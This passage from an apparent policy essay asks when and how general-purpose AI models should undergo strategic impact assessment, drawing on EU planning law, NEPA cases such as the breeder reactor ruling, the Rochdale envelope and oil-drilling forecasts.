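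Assessors who apply the project-style method to a general-purpose model soon lack a baseline and a list of uses. Working from objectives is more promising. For example, a health ministry could ask whether a policy on AI would help patients who speak little English get treated as promptly as everyone else, without forecasting every product hospitals might buy. But the ministry would still need a policy to assess, and with AI it is not obvious what that policy would be.

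### What would the plan be for AI?

The EU directive would not cover a model release, because a private developer is not a public authority and the "projects" in EU law are construction works, installations and other interventions in the landscape. But the directive is a useful pattern because it directs attention to a decision that someone can still change and that shapes many later ones.

The release of a single model is the obvious decision to assess. The developer makes that decision and can still choose when and how to release the model. A release can have effects as broad as a plan's, but it comes about as late as a construction permit, when the developer has already chosen the training data and spent most of the money. An assessor who started before training could also compare a smaller model, a specialised one for medicine, or one trained without certain hazardous material. How early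 the assessment needs to start is a hard question, which US agencies have faced with other new technologies.

A developer's series of models is more like a programme. The developer's executives and board decide which abilities to pursue next, how long to test each model and whether to publish weights at all. They could slow the series down, split it into specialised models, or adopt a rule that weights stay private until an equally capable model has been in use for a year. The assessor could also use evidence of how people used the last model to help predict how they will use the next, though it would help little in predicting entirely new products.

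Strategic assessment is difficult to apply to AI models because companies have commercial reasons to keep their plans for future models secret and can change those plans quickly. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown estimate that a full strategic assessment takes six to twelve months and typically costs $500,000 to $700,000, while a rapid one takes one or two months and costs $40,000 to $60,000. A large AI company can easily afford a full assessment, but it may release a new model before the assessment of the old one is done. Assessing the whole series once, with a rapid update for each model, seems more workable than doing a full study every time.

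Adoption in a single sector fits the framework test best. Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether public hospitals may use general-purpose models, and for what. It could instead hire more triage nurses or buy narrower software, or it could allow models only for letters and records at first, or begin with five hospitals. The ministry therefore has real choices about whether and where to use the models, and it can turn its decision into binding conditions for every hospital that later buys a product. The setting is also known, as it was for the triage tool.

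Not every sector has a ministry like that. In some countries hospitals, insurers and regulators would share the decision, and no central body decides whether freelance translators adopt a model. Even where a hospital has a policy, it may not stop a doctor from asking a chatbot a question on her own phone. An assessor who looks only at health would also miss fraud, or any harm that builds up across several sectors.

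The last candidate is a government's AI programme, which might pay for computing power, choose models for civil servants and set rules for public bodies. The cabinet or a lead ministry makes the decisions, and parliament usually approves the funding. The government could build a public model or buy a commercial one, use several suppliers or depend on one, or spend the money on something else.

The EU directive might cover the part of such a programme that says where data centres may go, if they count as listed projects, but it would not cover rules on using a model to process benefit claims. The directive might not apply at all to a programme that rests only on general executive power, as was the case with Ireland's planning framework, and a pure spending plan would be exempt. A company's involvement would not by itself change whether the directive applies. In 2023 the Court considered a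 masterplan that Dublin's city council had prepared with a property developer. According to A&L Goodbody's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, such a plan is covered if an authority adopts it and it binds those who grant consent.

EU lawmakers are more concerned with speed. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up assessments of plans as well as projects, as McCann FitzGerald's *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* explains. According to a document published by the Council of the European Union, the proposal complements a planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

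Sector adoption is the strongest of the four candidates because it has a known setting and someone who can impose conditions. But only the developer, not a health ministry, can change what a model can do or whether its weights become public, so a sector assessment would need an assessment of the series of models alongside it.

### Uses that need no consent

A wind plan differs most from a model release in what happens after the decision. The regional authority, or another public body that the plan binds, later decides on each wind farm. If the plan bans turbines within a kilometre of a village, a company that ignores the ban gets no permit. Most of those who build on a general-purpose model, whether a tutor, a spammer or a small software company, need no permit. An assessment of the model might recommend that builders test their products on patients who speak little English, but builders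 can ignore that advice without consequence.

This is a serious objection to relying on strategic assessment for mitigation. It matters less when the assessment is used to choose between alternatives, because a developer can compare a staged release with an immediate one whether or not anyone regulates the uses. The objection is also weaker in some sectors. Many countries require approval for medical software, public bodies can set conditions when they buy a product, and Canadian departments must assess systems that support decisions about people. Planning authorities also have less control than the comparison suggests, because they can refuse a wind farm but can't make a company build one in the right place.

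Developers that offer a model through an interface can also supply some of the missing control themselves, by banning certain uses in their terms and attaching conditions to others. A developer might require a company selling to hospitals to complete an assessment before connecting its product to patient records, and close the company's account if it does not. Terms this detailed would be much like the Court's "criteria and detailed rules".

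The developer's terms would still be a poor substitute for a permit. The developer earns money from the customers it polices, can change its terms at any time, and often has to rely on the customer's own account of what the product does. A customer who finds the terms too strict can move to a rival. Several developers could agree on common conditions, in line with the voluntary approach that Nooteboom recommends, but a company that didn't join would not have to follow them.

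Developers lose even this partial control when a model's weights can be downloaded. A licence can contain the same bans, and a large company may respect them for fear of a lawsuit, but the developer can rarely enforce them against someone who runs a private copy.

Taken literally, the framework test would then give a perverse result. Access through an interface with strict terms would need a strategic assessment, because the terms govern later uses. Publishing the weights without conditions would not need one, even though it is the choice the developer cannot undo, because, like Wallonia's indicative objectives, it sets no rules for anyone.

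The European Union's directive also lists criteria for judging whether effects are significant, and these could provide a better trigger for AI. They include how probable, lasting and reversible the effects are, and how many people they could reach. By those criteria, a developer's loss of control over later uses is a reason to assess a release more carefully. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights would have to finish the assessment first, because afterwards it could not enforce most of the conditions the assessors recommend.

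## When should a technology with unknown uses be assessed?

An assessment has to come before a model's weights are public, but that leaves open how long before. David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied technology policy, explained in 1980 why the timing is hard. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote this passage and point out that many who cite it ignore the rest of his work.

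Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone knew about both, and so much else depended on the car that changing it was slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets the reasoning out as a formal argument, which runs roughly like this:

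1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its effects or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. If they predict, they fail, because early predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So they fail either way.

Croy replies that most technologies are somewhere in between, with effects people can partly predict and designs they can partly change. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

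Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. He gave up on prediction and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and wanted society to keep several options open.

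Croy objects that this advice needs the predictions Collingridge had ruled out. Suppose making a product recallable adds $10 million to its cost, and a recall would save $200 million if the product turned out to be harmful. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 5%, so somebody has to estimate that chance. The objection is sound, but a rough estimate is often enough. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights doesn't need to know whether the chance of serious harm is 10% or 30% if either figure would justify waiting.

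Experience since 1980 also suggests that Collingridge was too pessimistic. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews roughly forty years of managing environmental and safety risks. Control worked fairly well where a new technology did harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. It also worked for civil aviation and even nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, because a small number of competent organisations could build several layers of safety into their equipment and routines. Control was harder where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, or where the technology's capabilities were diffuse and hard to define.

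General-purpose models have features of both groups. A few companies train the most capable models and could build precautions into how they run them. But the harm depends heavily on what millions of other people do with the models, and the models' capabilities are "diffuse and hard to define".

### The breeder reactor case

Seven years before Collingridge's book, the federal appeals court in Washington had to decide when an agency should assess a technology it was still developing, the liquid metal fast breeder reactor. Ordinary nuclear reactors depend on uranium-235, which is rare. In a breeder, some neutrons leave the core and strike a blanket of uranium-238, which is far more common, and turn it into plutonium-239, another reactor fuel. After about ten years, a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size.

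The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency then in charge of nuclear power, had built experimental breeder reactors in the 1950s. By 1968 it had a ten-volume plan for developing the technology and an industry to sell it. In June 1971 President Nixon committed the country to successfully demonstrating the technology by 1980. Congress gave the programme $130 million for fiscal 1972, and the Commission expected federal spending to pass $2 billion.

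The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific issues to the public, sued for an environmental impact statement on the whole programme. The Commission agreed that it had to write a statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and it had already finished two such statements. But it argued that assessing the whole programme would mean looking "into the crystal ball" and the result "would be meaningless in terms of content". It was preparing an "environmental survey" instead, but did not make clear whether the survey would follow NEPA's procedures.

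The trial judge sided with the Commission, although the timing bothered him. He told the lawyers that both sides agreed nobody had needed a statement at the stage of E = mc², and that one would surely be needed long before a thousand breeder reactors were running. He wanted to know at what point between the two a statement became necessary.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed his decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge J. Skelly Wright first rejected the view that NEPA covered only particular facilities. He reasoned that an agency takes an action whenever its decision allows someone else to affect the environment, as when it grants a licence. By developing the breeder, the Commission was doing the same for electricity companies, which could not build breeder plants until the technology existed.

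Wright also argued on economic grounds that once a government has spent heavily to make a technology commercially viable, the spending itself becomes a reason to use it. Funding one technology also leaves less money for others, so today's research budgets help determine which kinds of power station a country can choose from in 10, 20 or 30 years. The Commission admitted that its spending on this breeder had slowed work on other new technologies, including rival breeder designs.

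A company that trains a general-purpose model likewise makes possible what other people later do with it. NEPA would not normally apply to a private company's research, but Wright's reasoning doesn't depend on who funds the research. Today's Supreme Court might not accept that reasoning, however. Under its *Seven County* ruling, agencies can leave separate projects that follow from a proposed one out of their assessments, and a breeder plant built by an electricity company could count as separate. A defender of Wright's view could answer that such plants were the programme's whole purpose.

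Wright rejected the crystal ball defence. He wrote that the Commission did not have to foresee the unforeseeable, but that the purpose of an impact statement is to predict effects before they happen, and that it should also show which effects are still unknown. He did not expect a forecast for 2000 to be as detailed or accurate as a forecast of traffic on a planned highway. The Commission had also already published a cost-benefit analysis that ran beyond 2000, though it put no figure on environmental costs. It had used the forecasts in that analysis to persuade Congress to fund the programme.

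An AI developer that forecasts its sales for investors can also forecast some of its model's effects. For example, if it can estimate how many hospitals will pay for products built on its model, it can also roughly estimate how many patients those products will affect.

### The four questions

That left the timing, which Wright called the most difficult question in the case. A statement has to come late enough to contain meaningful information and early enough to influence decisions. He listed four questions for finding the balance:

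1. How likely is the technology to become commercially viable, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information already exists about its effects, and about the alternatives and their effects?
3. How far is the programme making irreversible commitments and closing off options?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

The court answered these questions mostly from the Commission's own documents. Commercial use seemed likely because the president, Congress and the Commission all expected it, and the court did not consider a schedule running to 1980 remote. Plenty of information was available. The impact statement for the first demonstration plant estimated how much radioactive waste a single commercial breeder would produce in a year, and other studies forecast the number of breeders, so an assessor could multiply the two to estimate the total waste per year. The programme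 was costing more than $100 million a year. As for severity, the Commission expected 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

All four answers supported the same conclusion, so the court did not have to say what an agency should do when they conflict. They will often conflict for a new AI model, because its possible effects may be severe while information about them is scarce.

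The court left the initial decision on timing to the agency but wanted it to reconsider that decision regularly, perhaps every year, and to give written reasons whenever it decided a statement would be premature. The Commission had done neither. The ruling did not stop work on the breeder, and the plaintiffs had not asked for that.

Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, found the test "only moderately helpful". They argued that commercial prospects are hard to judge and should affect how detailed a statement is, not whether an agency writes one. A project decades from the market can still take money from its rivals. They also thought the second question somewhat misleading, because writing a statement and inviting comments produces new information. They had similar doubts about the fourth question. They considered the third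 useful but expected ambiguous answers.

Miller and colleagues proposed that each agency adopt rules announcing in advance at which stages it would write statements and what each would cover. An agency that is eager to proceed and asks the four questions afresh each time can always find a reason why it is too early to write one. It would have more trouble ignoring a published schedule that a court could enforce.

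### The forecast for 2000

In a 1969 cost-benefit analysis, the Commission predicted that companies would build 49 breeder plants in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s, for a total of 502 by 2000. In December 1972 it forecast that breeder capacity in 2000 would equal the country's total generating capacity in 1972. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), the Commission estimated that breeders would supply a quarter of US electricity in 2000.

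The actual share was zero, because no American electricity company was running a breeder reactor in 2000. Congress had stopped funding the first demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983.

The court's answer to its first question was therefore badly wrong. Wright had called commercial use "far from speculative", mainly because the breeder's funders and developers were confident. But they had every reason to sound confident, and a large budget shows only that a government wants a technology to succeed. The same caution applies to AI companies' forecasts, although a company that already has many paying customers has much better evidence than the Commission had.

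It doesn't follow that the court should have waited. The waste forecast had two parts:

total waste per year = number of plants × waste per plant

The waste per plant was an engineering estimate that didn't depend on how many plants were built, so only the number of plants was a guess about the future. An assessor could have shown Congress a table of the waste from 10, 100 and 500 plants and the land needed to store it, which would have been useful whether or not the industry grew. A similar table for a general-purpose model is harder to produce because the harm per use also varies between deployers, as with the triage tool.

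Another argument for starting early is that if an agency doesn't assess a technology that succeeds, the country may have to live with effects it could have avoided. Assessing one that later fails wastes the money spent on the study and perhaps delays the work, so the argument is strongest when the study is cheap and the work can continue in the meantime, as it did with the breeder.

Early assessment also carries a risk, because an assessor who accepts the sponsor's forecast will overstate the benefits along with the harms, and the statement may then help win support for the programme. A forecast can even help bring about what it predicts. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", in which energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it, and customers then use more because supply is plentiful. The circle did not save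 the breeder reactor, but it could easily operate in AI, where a company that expects huge demand builds data centres and then has a strong incentive to find uses for them.

### What courts and agencies did with the test

In August 1973, less than two months after the ruling, the Council on Environmental Quality added the four-part test to its guidelines for federal agencies. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *CEQ Issues Revised NEPA Guidelines* (1973), agencies with major technology programmes were to periodically review when to prepare an environmental impact statement, and to give brief written reasons when they decided against one.

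Three years later the Supreme Court limited the test in a case about coal. Environmental groups wanted one impact statement for all coal development in the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of four states. The Interior Department had assessed its national leasing programme and several local mining proposals, but said it had no plan for the region. The D.C. Circuit, in another opinion by Wright, found that officials were "contemplating" a regional programme. The court used the four questions to decide when they should begin a statement.

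In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for seven justices that NEPA "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". An agency must issue a final statement when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and nobody had proposed a regional plan. Without one, Powell added, nobody could predict how much mining there would be, so there was nothing definite to assess. But he accepted that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have combined effects on a region.

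Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, defended the four questions. He argued that if courts can't intervene until there is a formal proposal, the agency will already have made its basic decision and will then look for reasons to justify it.

*Kleppe* probably did not overrule the breeder case. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) considered it "far from clear" that the justices would have reversed that result, because the Commission admitted that it had a breeder programme. But the commentary warned that agencies could often arrange their activities to minimise their duties, especially when they only approved private companies' proposals. An AI developer could easily do the same by never writing down a plan for its series of models. Each release would then look like a separate decision, and nobody would have to assess the direction of the whole series.

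In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued binding regulations that allowed agencies to assess broad programmes "by stage of technological development". The rule covered federal or federally assisted research, development and demonstration programmes for new technologies that could have significant effects if applied. Agencies had to have the statement ready before investment or commitment reached a stage "likely to determine subsequent development or restrict later alternatives". This made the deadline depend on Wright's third question, which Miller and colleagues had thought the most useful of the four. His fourth question survived as the condition that effects could be significant, but the regulations left out the other two, on commercial prospects and the state of knowledge.

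### Releasing bacteria

The next test case was genetic engineering. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, made by moving genes from one organism to another. The guidelines banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. The accompanying impact statement warned that if a dangerous organism escaped and multiplied, stopping the experiments "would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent".

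In 1978, without preparing a new impact statement, the NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions to the ban. Five years later the director approved a field test by two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Certain bacteria help frost form on crops. The scientists had altered some so that they no longer did this, and wanted to spray them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping they would displace the natural kind. The NIH's advisory committee had first backed the plan 7–5, with two abstentions, then voted 19–0 in favour after the scientists cut the test sites from six to one.

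Environmental groups sued, and a trial judge blocked both the test and all other releases that needed NIH approval. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld only the block on the Berkeley test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), another decision written by Wright. The NIH had named the spread of altered organisms as a major hazard in its own impact statement, yet the record of its review contained only one sentence on the subject, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. In that sentence, the NIH wrote that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but it did not address what the surviving bacteria might do.

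Under the regulations of the time, highly uncertain effects were one of the reasons for writing a full environmental impact statement, so the NIH could not avoid writing one by saying that the effects were unknown. In Canada's questionnaire for algorithms, by contrast, officials who don't know an answer choose the option with the lowest score.

Wright was more lenient about the wider policy. He held that the 1978 change was not the "point of commitment", because the NIH could still refuse each experiment. He did not order a programmatic statement on releases in general, but he told the NIH to consider seriously whether to write one, since it was about to receive a stream of applications for a technology with unknown effects. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought a programmatic statement would be neither practical nor prudent, because opponents could use it to delay a promising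 science. His worry had some basis, since the Berkeley test had been due to start in May 1984 and the first approved field test of altered bacteria in the United States did not begin until 1987.

Under the decision, the critical moment is the release itself, when organisms that can reproduce leave containment. Publishing a model's weights is a similar step and just as hard to undo. However, the court's approach worked only because the NIH approved experiments one at a time. If the agency had abolished the ban altogether in 1978, that change would have been the point of commitment.

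### After the 2025 repeal

The Council rescinded the 1978 rule with the rest of its regulations in April 2025, but part of it survives in individual agencies' procedures. In June 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) adopted a rule that still lists "by stage of technological development" as a way to organise a programmatic review. The VA's *Programmatic NEPA documents* (2026) also allows officials to begin such a review before anyone starts a specific project.

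The section keeps the phrase but not the deadline that followed it. It doesn't require the VA to finish a review before its investment restricts later choices, or to review a technology programme at all. NEPA is still in force, and lawyers can still cite the two D.C. Circuit decisions, but there is no longer a government-wide rule on when officials should assess a technology under development.

### Four points in a model's life

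Suppose a developer that already sells one general-purpose model is planning the next. It could carry out an assessment at any of four points.

| Point | What the developer knows | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How people use the present model; the planned size, data and cost of the next | Nearly everything, including whether to train the model |
| Before internal use | Early test results for the new model | Who in the company may use it, for what, and under what monitoring; further training |
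| Before release | Results from staff use and outside testers | The date, the first customers, the conditions of use, and whether to publish the weights |
| After release | What customers do with the model, if it runs on the developer's computers | Refusals, accounts and access through an interface; almost nothing about published weights |

**Before training**, the developer can easily answer Wright's first question, because it already has customers and will probably be selling them the new model soon after it is ready. The breeder's backers, by contrast, were predicting sales of a product that nobody had yet sold. The second and fourth questions are harder because, although the developer knows a good deal about how people use the present model, it can only estimate which new abilities the next one will have and how much harm they could do.

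The third question is still the reason to assess before training, because a developer that has paid for the training is unlikely to discard the result. So an assessment at this point should be fairly short and concentrate on the alternatives. Companies may sign contracts for chips and data centres even earlier, long before they decide exactly what to train. Since a commitment to a data centre shapes several models, the assessment should cover the series as well as the next model.

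**Before internal use**, the developer can test the actual model. Internal use can affect people outside the organization, because staff may use the model to write software and run experiments for its successors. Those successors can then arrive sooner, which leaves less time to study each one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for when to make an assessment. The threshold applies when AI speeds up the company's progress by a certain amount, whether that speed-up is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

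Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

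The breeder decision calls for a threshold that counts expected effects. If Anthropic had to wait until it had observed the full speed-up, the faster research might already have produced the next model. The weakness of such a threshold is that the company judges its own expectations. Wright warned that an agency whose job is to develop a technology may play down its harmful effects, and METR, in a separate review, found that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate very well either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with few of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

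**Before release**, the developer knows much more about the model, and outside testers can add to that knowledge. But the developer still can't observe the products other companies will build. EU law places some duties on developers at this stage, and the US government has begun to look at models too. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

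The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

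Thirty days is probably enough to run many tests for dangerous abilities, and a bad result could still lead to a delay or a narrower release. But by then it is too late to compare the model with a smaller or more specialised one, and the time is tight even for a rapid strategic assessment. The framework also does little to inform the public. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to accept the Atomic Energy Commission's "environmental survey" in place of an impact statement unless the survey followed NEPA's procedures, partly because a statement must inform Congress and the public as well as the agency. Some results, such as instructions for making a weapon, should stay secret, but that is no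 reason to conceal which kinds of risk the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

**After release**, assessors can answer the second question well, at least if the model stays on the developer's computers. But the answers may come too late to be of much use. For example, a hospital that has retrained its nurses around a triage tool will resist losing it, and the developer will want to keep the hospital as a customer. Still, the June withdrawal shows that a government can have a model taken off the market while the developer controls access to it.

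No single time is right for the whole assessment. The third question is the best guide to timing, and the others are more useful for deciding how much detail to expect. So the developer should write an assessment before each step it can't easily reverse, starting with a short comparison of alternatives before training, followed by a much fuller study before release. It should finish the fullest study before publishing any weights. It could reuse most of each document in the next and announce the schedule in advance, as Miller and colleagues wanted agencies to do.

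This would take time, and a developer that paused at every stage might fall behind a rival that didn't. The delay would be shorter if the assessors worked while training and testing continued, and the developer held back only the irreversible steps until the assessment was done.

### When to assess again

Even a good assessment goes out of date. Under the Council's 1978 regulations, an agency had to supplement an impact statement if the action changed substantially in ways that mattered for the environment, or if there were significant new circumstances or information. Both tests carry over to AI, but someone has to specify what they mean for a model.

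The most obvious time to assess a model is when the model itself changes, even if it is not released as a new model with a new name. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that many recent gains in mathematics, software and scientific reasoning have come from further training after the main training run, and from letting models do more computing when they answer. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without repeating the main training run, the most expensive step, and an assessment tied only to large training runs would miss the change.

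A change in how people access the model should also prompt a new assessment. If the developer assessed it for use through an interface and later publishes the weights, most of the mitigations in the old assessment will no longer work. Giving the model new tools, such as access to bank accounts or laboratory equipment, could also turn a harmless mistake into a serious one.

New information includes ordinary facts about use as well as incidents and unexpected test results. Suppose the assessors assumed that 1% of requests would concern medical treatment, and the developer's records later show 6%. Medical requests would then be six times as common as they had planned for, even if the model had not changed. If they had set a trigger for reassessment at, for example, 3%, they would have returned sooner. The assessors can set such triggers at the start, before anyone has a product to defend, and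 the developer can check them automatically.

Figures like these show only the changes that someone thought to measure, so the developer also needs regular reviews. Wright suggested that agencies with long research programmes might reconsider the timing every year. That was reasonable for a reactor with a twelve-year schedule but is slow for a company that releases several models a year. The VA may normally rely on a programmatic document for five years before re-examining it, which would be far too long for such a company. A review every few months, plus one whenever the model or its release changes substantially, would fit the pace of development better.

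Once a model's weights are published, the developer would have to rely on other people's reports. Regulators, hospitals and researchers could report incidents to a common body, and these reports could prompt a new assessment. Its results would come too late to change the copies already in circulation, but they could help the developer decide whether to publish the weights of its next model.

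## How can effects be predicted when the uses cannot be listed?

A developer that assesses a model before release has to describe the effects of uses nobody has chosen yet. Environmental assessors face a smaller version of this problem when a company seeks permission before finishing its design. British planners limit what the company may build and assess the worst outcome within those limits, while American agencies more often forecast what companies will probably do.

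### The Rochdale envelope

In 1998 a property company and a public agency applied for outline permission to build a business park called Kingsway in Rochdale, in northern England. Outline permission approves a development in principle and leaves details such as design and landscaping for later. The applicants did not yet know who would occupy the buildings, so their consultants assessed an illustrative plan and an "indicative schedule" of land uses. The council's permission did not require the builders to follow either document, so they could have built a different park from the one assessed. Mr Justice Sullivan quashed the permission in 1999 for that reason.

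The applicants returned with firm limits for each of 20 plots. The largest building, a warehouse on plot T, could cover 80,412 square metres and stand 25 metres high. This time the council's conditions tied the builders to the layout, heights and mitigation in the assessment. An opponent argued that the law still required a full design for every building. Sullivan disagreed in the High Court case *R v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Milne* (2000). He reasoned that a statement that made up those details would be "an immensely detailed work of fiction", because nobody could know them until tenants came forward.

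Planners now call this method the Rochdale envelope. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice Note Nine* (2018) explained how to use it for large infrastructure projects in England and Wales, roughly as follows:

1. The company explains which details are still open, and why.
2. It sets limits on them, such as a maximum number of turbines and a maximum blade height.
3. For each kind of effect, assessors find the combination within the limits that would do the most harm, and assess that.
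4. They plan mitigation that could cope with it.
5. The authority writes the limits into the permission.

The worst combination can differ from one effect to another. On the ridge above the two villages, the tallest turbines might be worst for the view, while a larger number of shorter ones might be worst for the peat. An envelope can therefore contain several worst cases that no single wind farm could produce together.

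The developer of a London housing scheme wanted to build 614 homes in buildings of up to 26 storeys, but the limits in its 2015 outline permission did not allow buildings that tall. It therefore applied for a separate, detailed permission, according to *R (Dennis) v London Borough of Southwark* (2024).

The opponent in Rochdale also objected that a worst-case study shows only whether the worst outcome is tolerable, when an assessment should look for the best one. Sullivan answered that mitigation strong enough for the worst case would improve the outcome. That is true, but the company has little reason to look for a better design once the worst one is acceptable. Sullivan also left the authority free to demand more detail or refuse permission if the company asked for more flexibility than it needed.

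The Planning Inspectorate withdrew the advice note on 27 July 2026 and moved the subject into its general advice on environmental assessment. In *Infrastructure Planning Blog 61*, the law firm TLT found the new wording stricter about flexibility, although the basic method remains. Inspectors had also told a solar farm developer that the envelope did not excuse inadequate surveys. TLT's lawyers worry that a strict reading of that warning could defeat the envelope's purpose. The warning seems fair for an AI developer, who can't use uncertainty about a model's future uses to justify skipping tests that could be run today.

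### Forecasting oil wells

The US Bureau of Land Management has a similar problem on a larger scale. When it plans how to manage federal land with oil and gas under it, it doesn't know which companies will drill there or exactly where. It therefore commissions a "reasonably foreseeable development scenario", a forecast of drilling over the next 20 years or so. The forecast leaves out restrictions the agency might impose, so that planners can use it as a baseline for comparing plans.

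*Reasonably Foreseeable Development Scenario for Oil and Gas Activities* (Engler, 2023) forecasts drilling in the area around Carlsbad, New Mexico. Engler divided the area's oil and gas into "plays", groups of deposits with similar geology, and studied how many wells companies had drilled in each between 2011 and 2021 and how much those wells produced. He also used official oil price forecasts, because drilling had closely followed the price. He predicted 19,600 new wells in 20 years, 12,500 of them on federal land.

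Most of the effects follow by multiplication. Fracturing the rock around a two-mile horizontal well takes about 465,000 barrels of water, so roughly 17,500 such wells would need:

17,500 × 465,000 ≈ 8.1 billion barrels

Engler also estimated that roads, pipelines and well pads would disturb another 33,300 acres. The agency can study that total without knowing where each well will go, but it can't tell which ranchers will have roads across their land.

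The number of wells is the weak part of the forecast, and Engler compared the previous one with the wells later completed. In 2014, forecasters rated the Wolfcamp play "moderate", meaning 25 to 50 wells a year. Companies completed an average of 375 a year there from 2015 to 2021 (another of his tables gives 339), about seven times the top of the range. Other forecasts were too high. Forecasters expected 50 to 100 wells a year in the Delaware Mountain Group, for example, but companies completed an average of 16.

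The forecasters' notes on the Wolfcamp correctly mention more oil development with horizontal wells, but the forecasters misjudged how fast this use would spread. Between 2011 and 2021, the horizontal share of new wells in the area rose from a third to 97%, and the wells grew longer. An earlier forecast had also named two untapped resources as possible targets, but companies were not pursuing either by 2023. Engler's own method mostly extends the recent past, and he writes that predicting unknown new technologies, or their impact, "is not feasible".

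An AI developer could build the same kind of scenario from how people used its last model. It would probably predict familiar uses well but do poorly on uses that a new ability suddenly makes easy. Forecasting a range would be safer than forecasting a single figure, but a range can also be wrong, as the Wolfcamp forecast was.

### When the information does not exist

Under the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 NEPA rules, an agency had to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If it could not obtain the information and went ahead anyway, it had to write a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely that case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), for example, a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay.

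Agencies complained that someone could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the worst-case rule with four duties. The agency had to:

- state what information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist; and
- estimate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

An agency still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as credible evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), and the rule lasted until the 2025 repeal. Under a narrower provision that Congress added to NEPA in 2023, an agency deciding which level of review an action needs doesn't have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and delay are reasonable.

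The American worst case caused trouble because it had no limits. In Rochdale, the warehouse could be ugly and 25 metres high, but not 100. Assessments of general-purpose models need such limits even more, because people can imagine almost any disaster involving one. The four duties of 1986 are still useful for what remains unknown within them. A developer could write, for instance, that it does not know how often tired nurses accept a wrong summary of a patient's notes, explain why that matters, and give its best estimate.

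The demand for credible evidence is harder to apply to a new model. If the model can do something no earlier model could, nobody will have studied any resulting harm, and a developer could dismiss almost any warning as conjecture. A warning therefore needs some evidence about the model itself.

### What tests can show

Capability tests provide some of the evidence for predicting effects. Testers give the model tasks with known answers, or tasks that experts can grade, and count how many it completes. A developer can do this before release without knowing who will use the model. A high score shows that a use is possible, which is often enough reason to take a risk seriously.

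A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence of what it can do than a success, because it might succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts, and millions of users will try all of these. Careful testers therefore try hard to get the best performance out of a model, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of its abilities.

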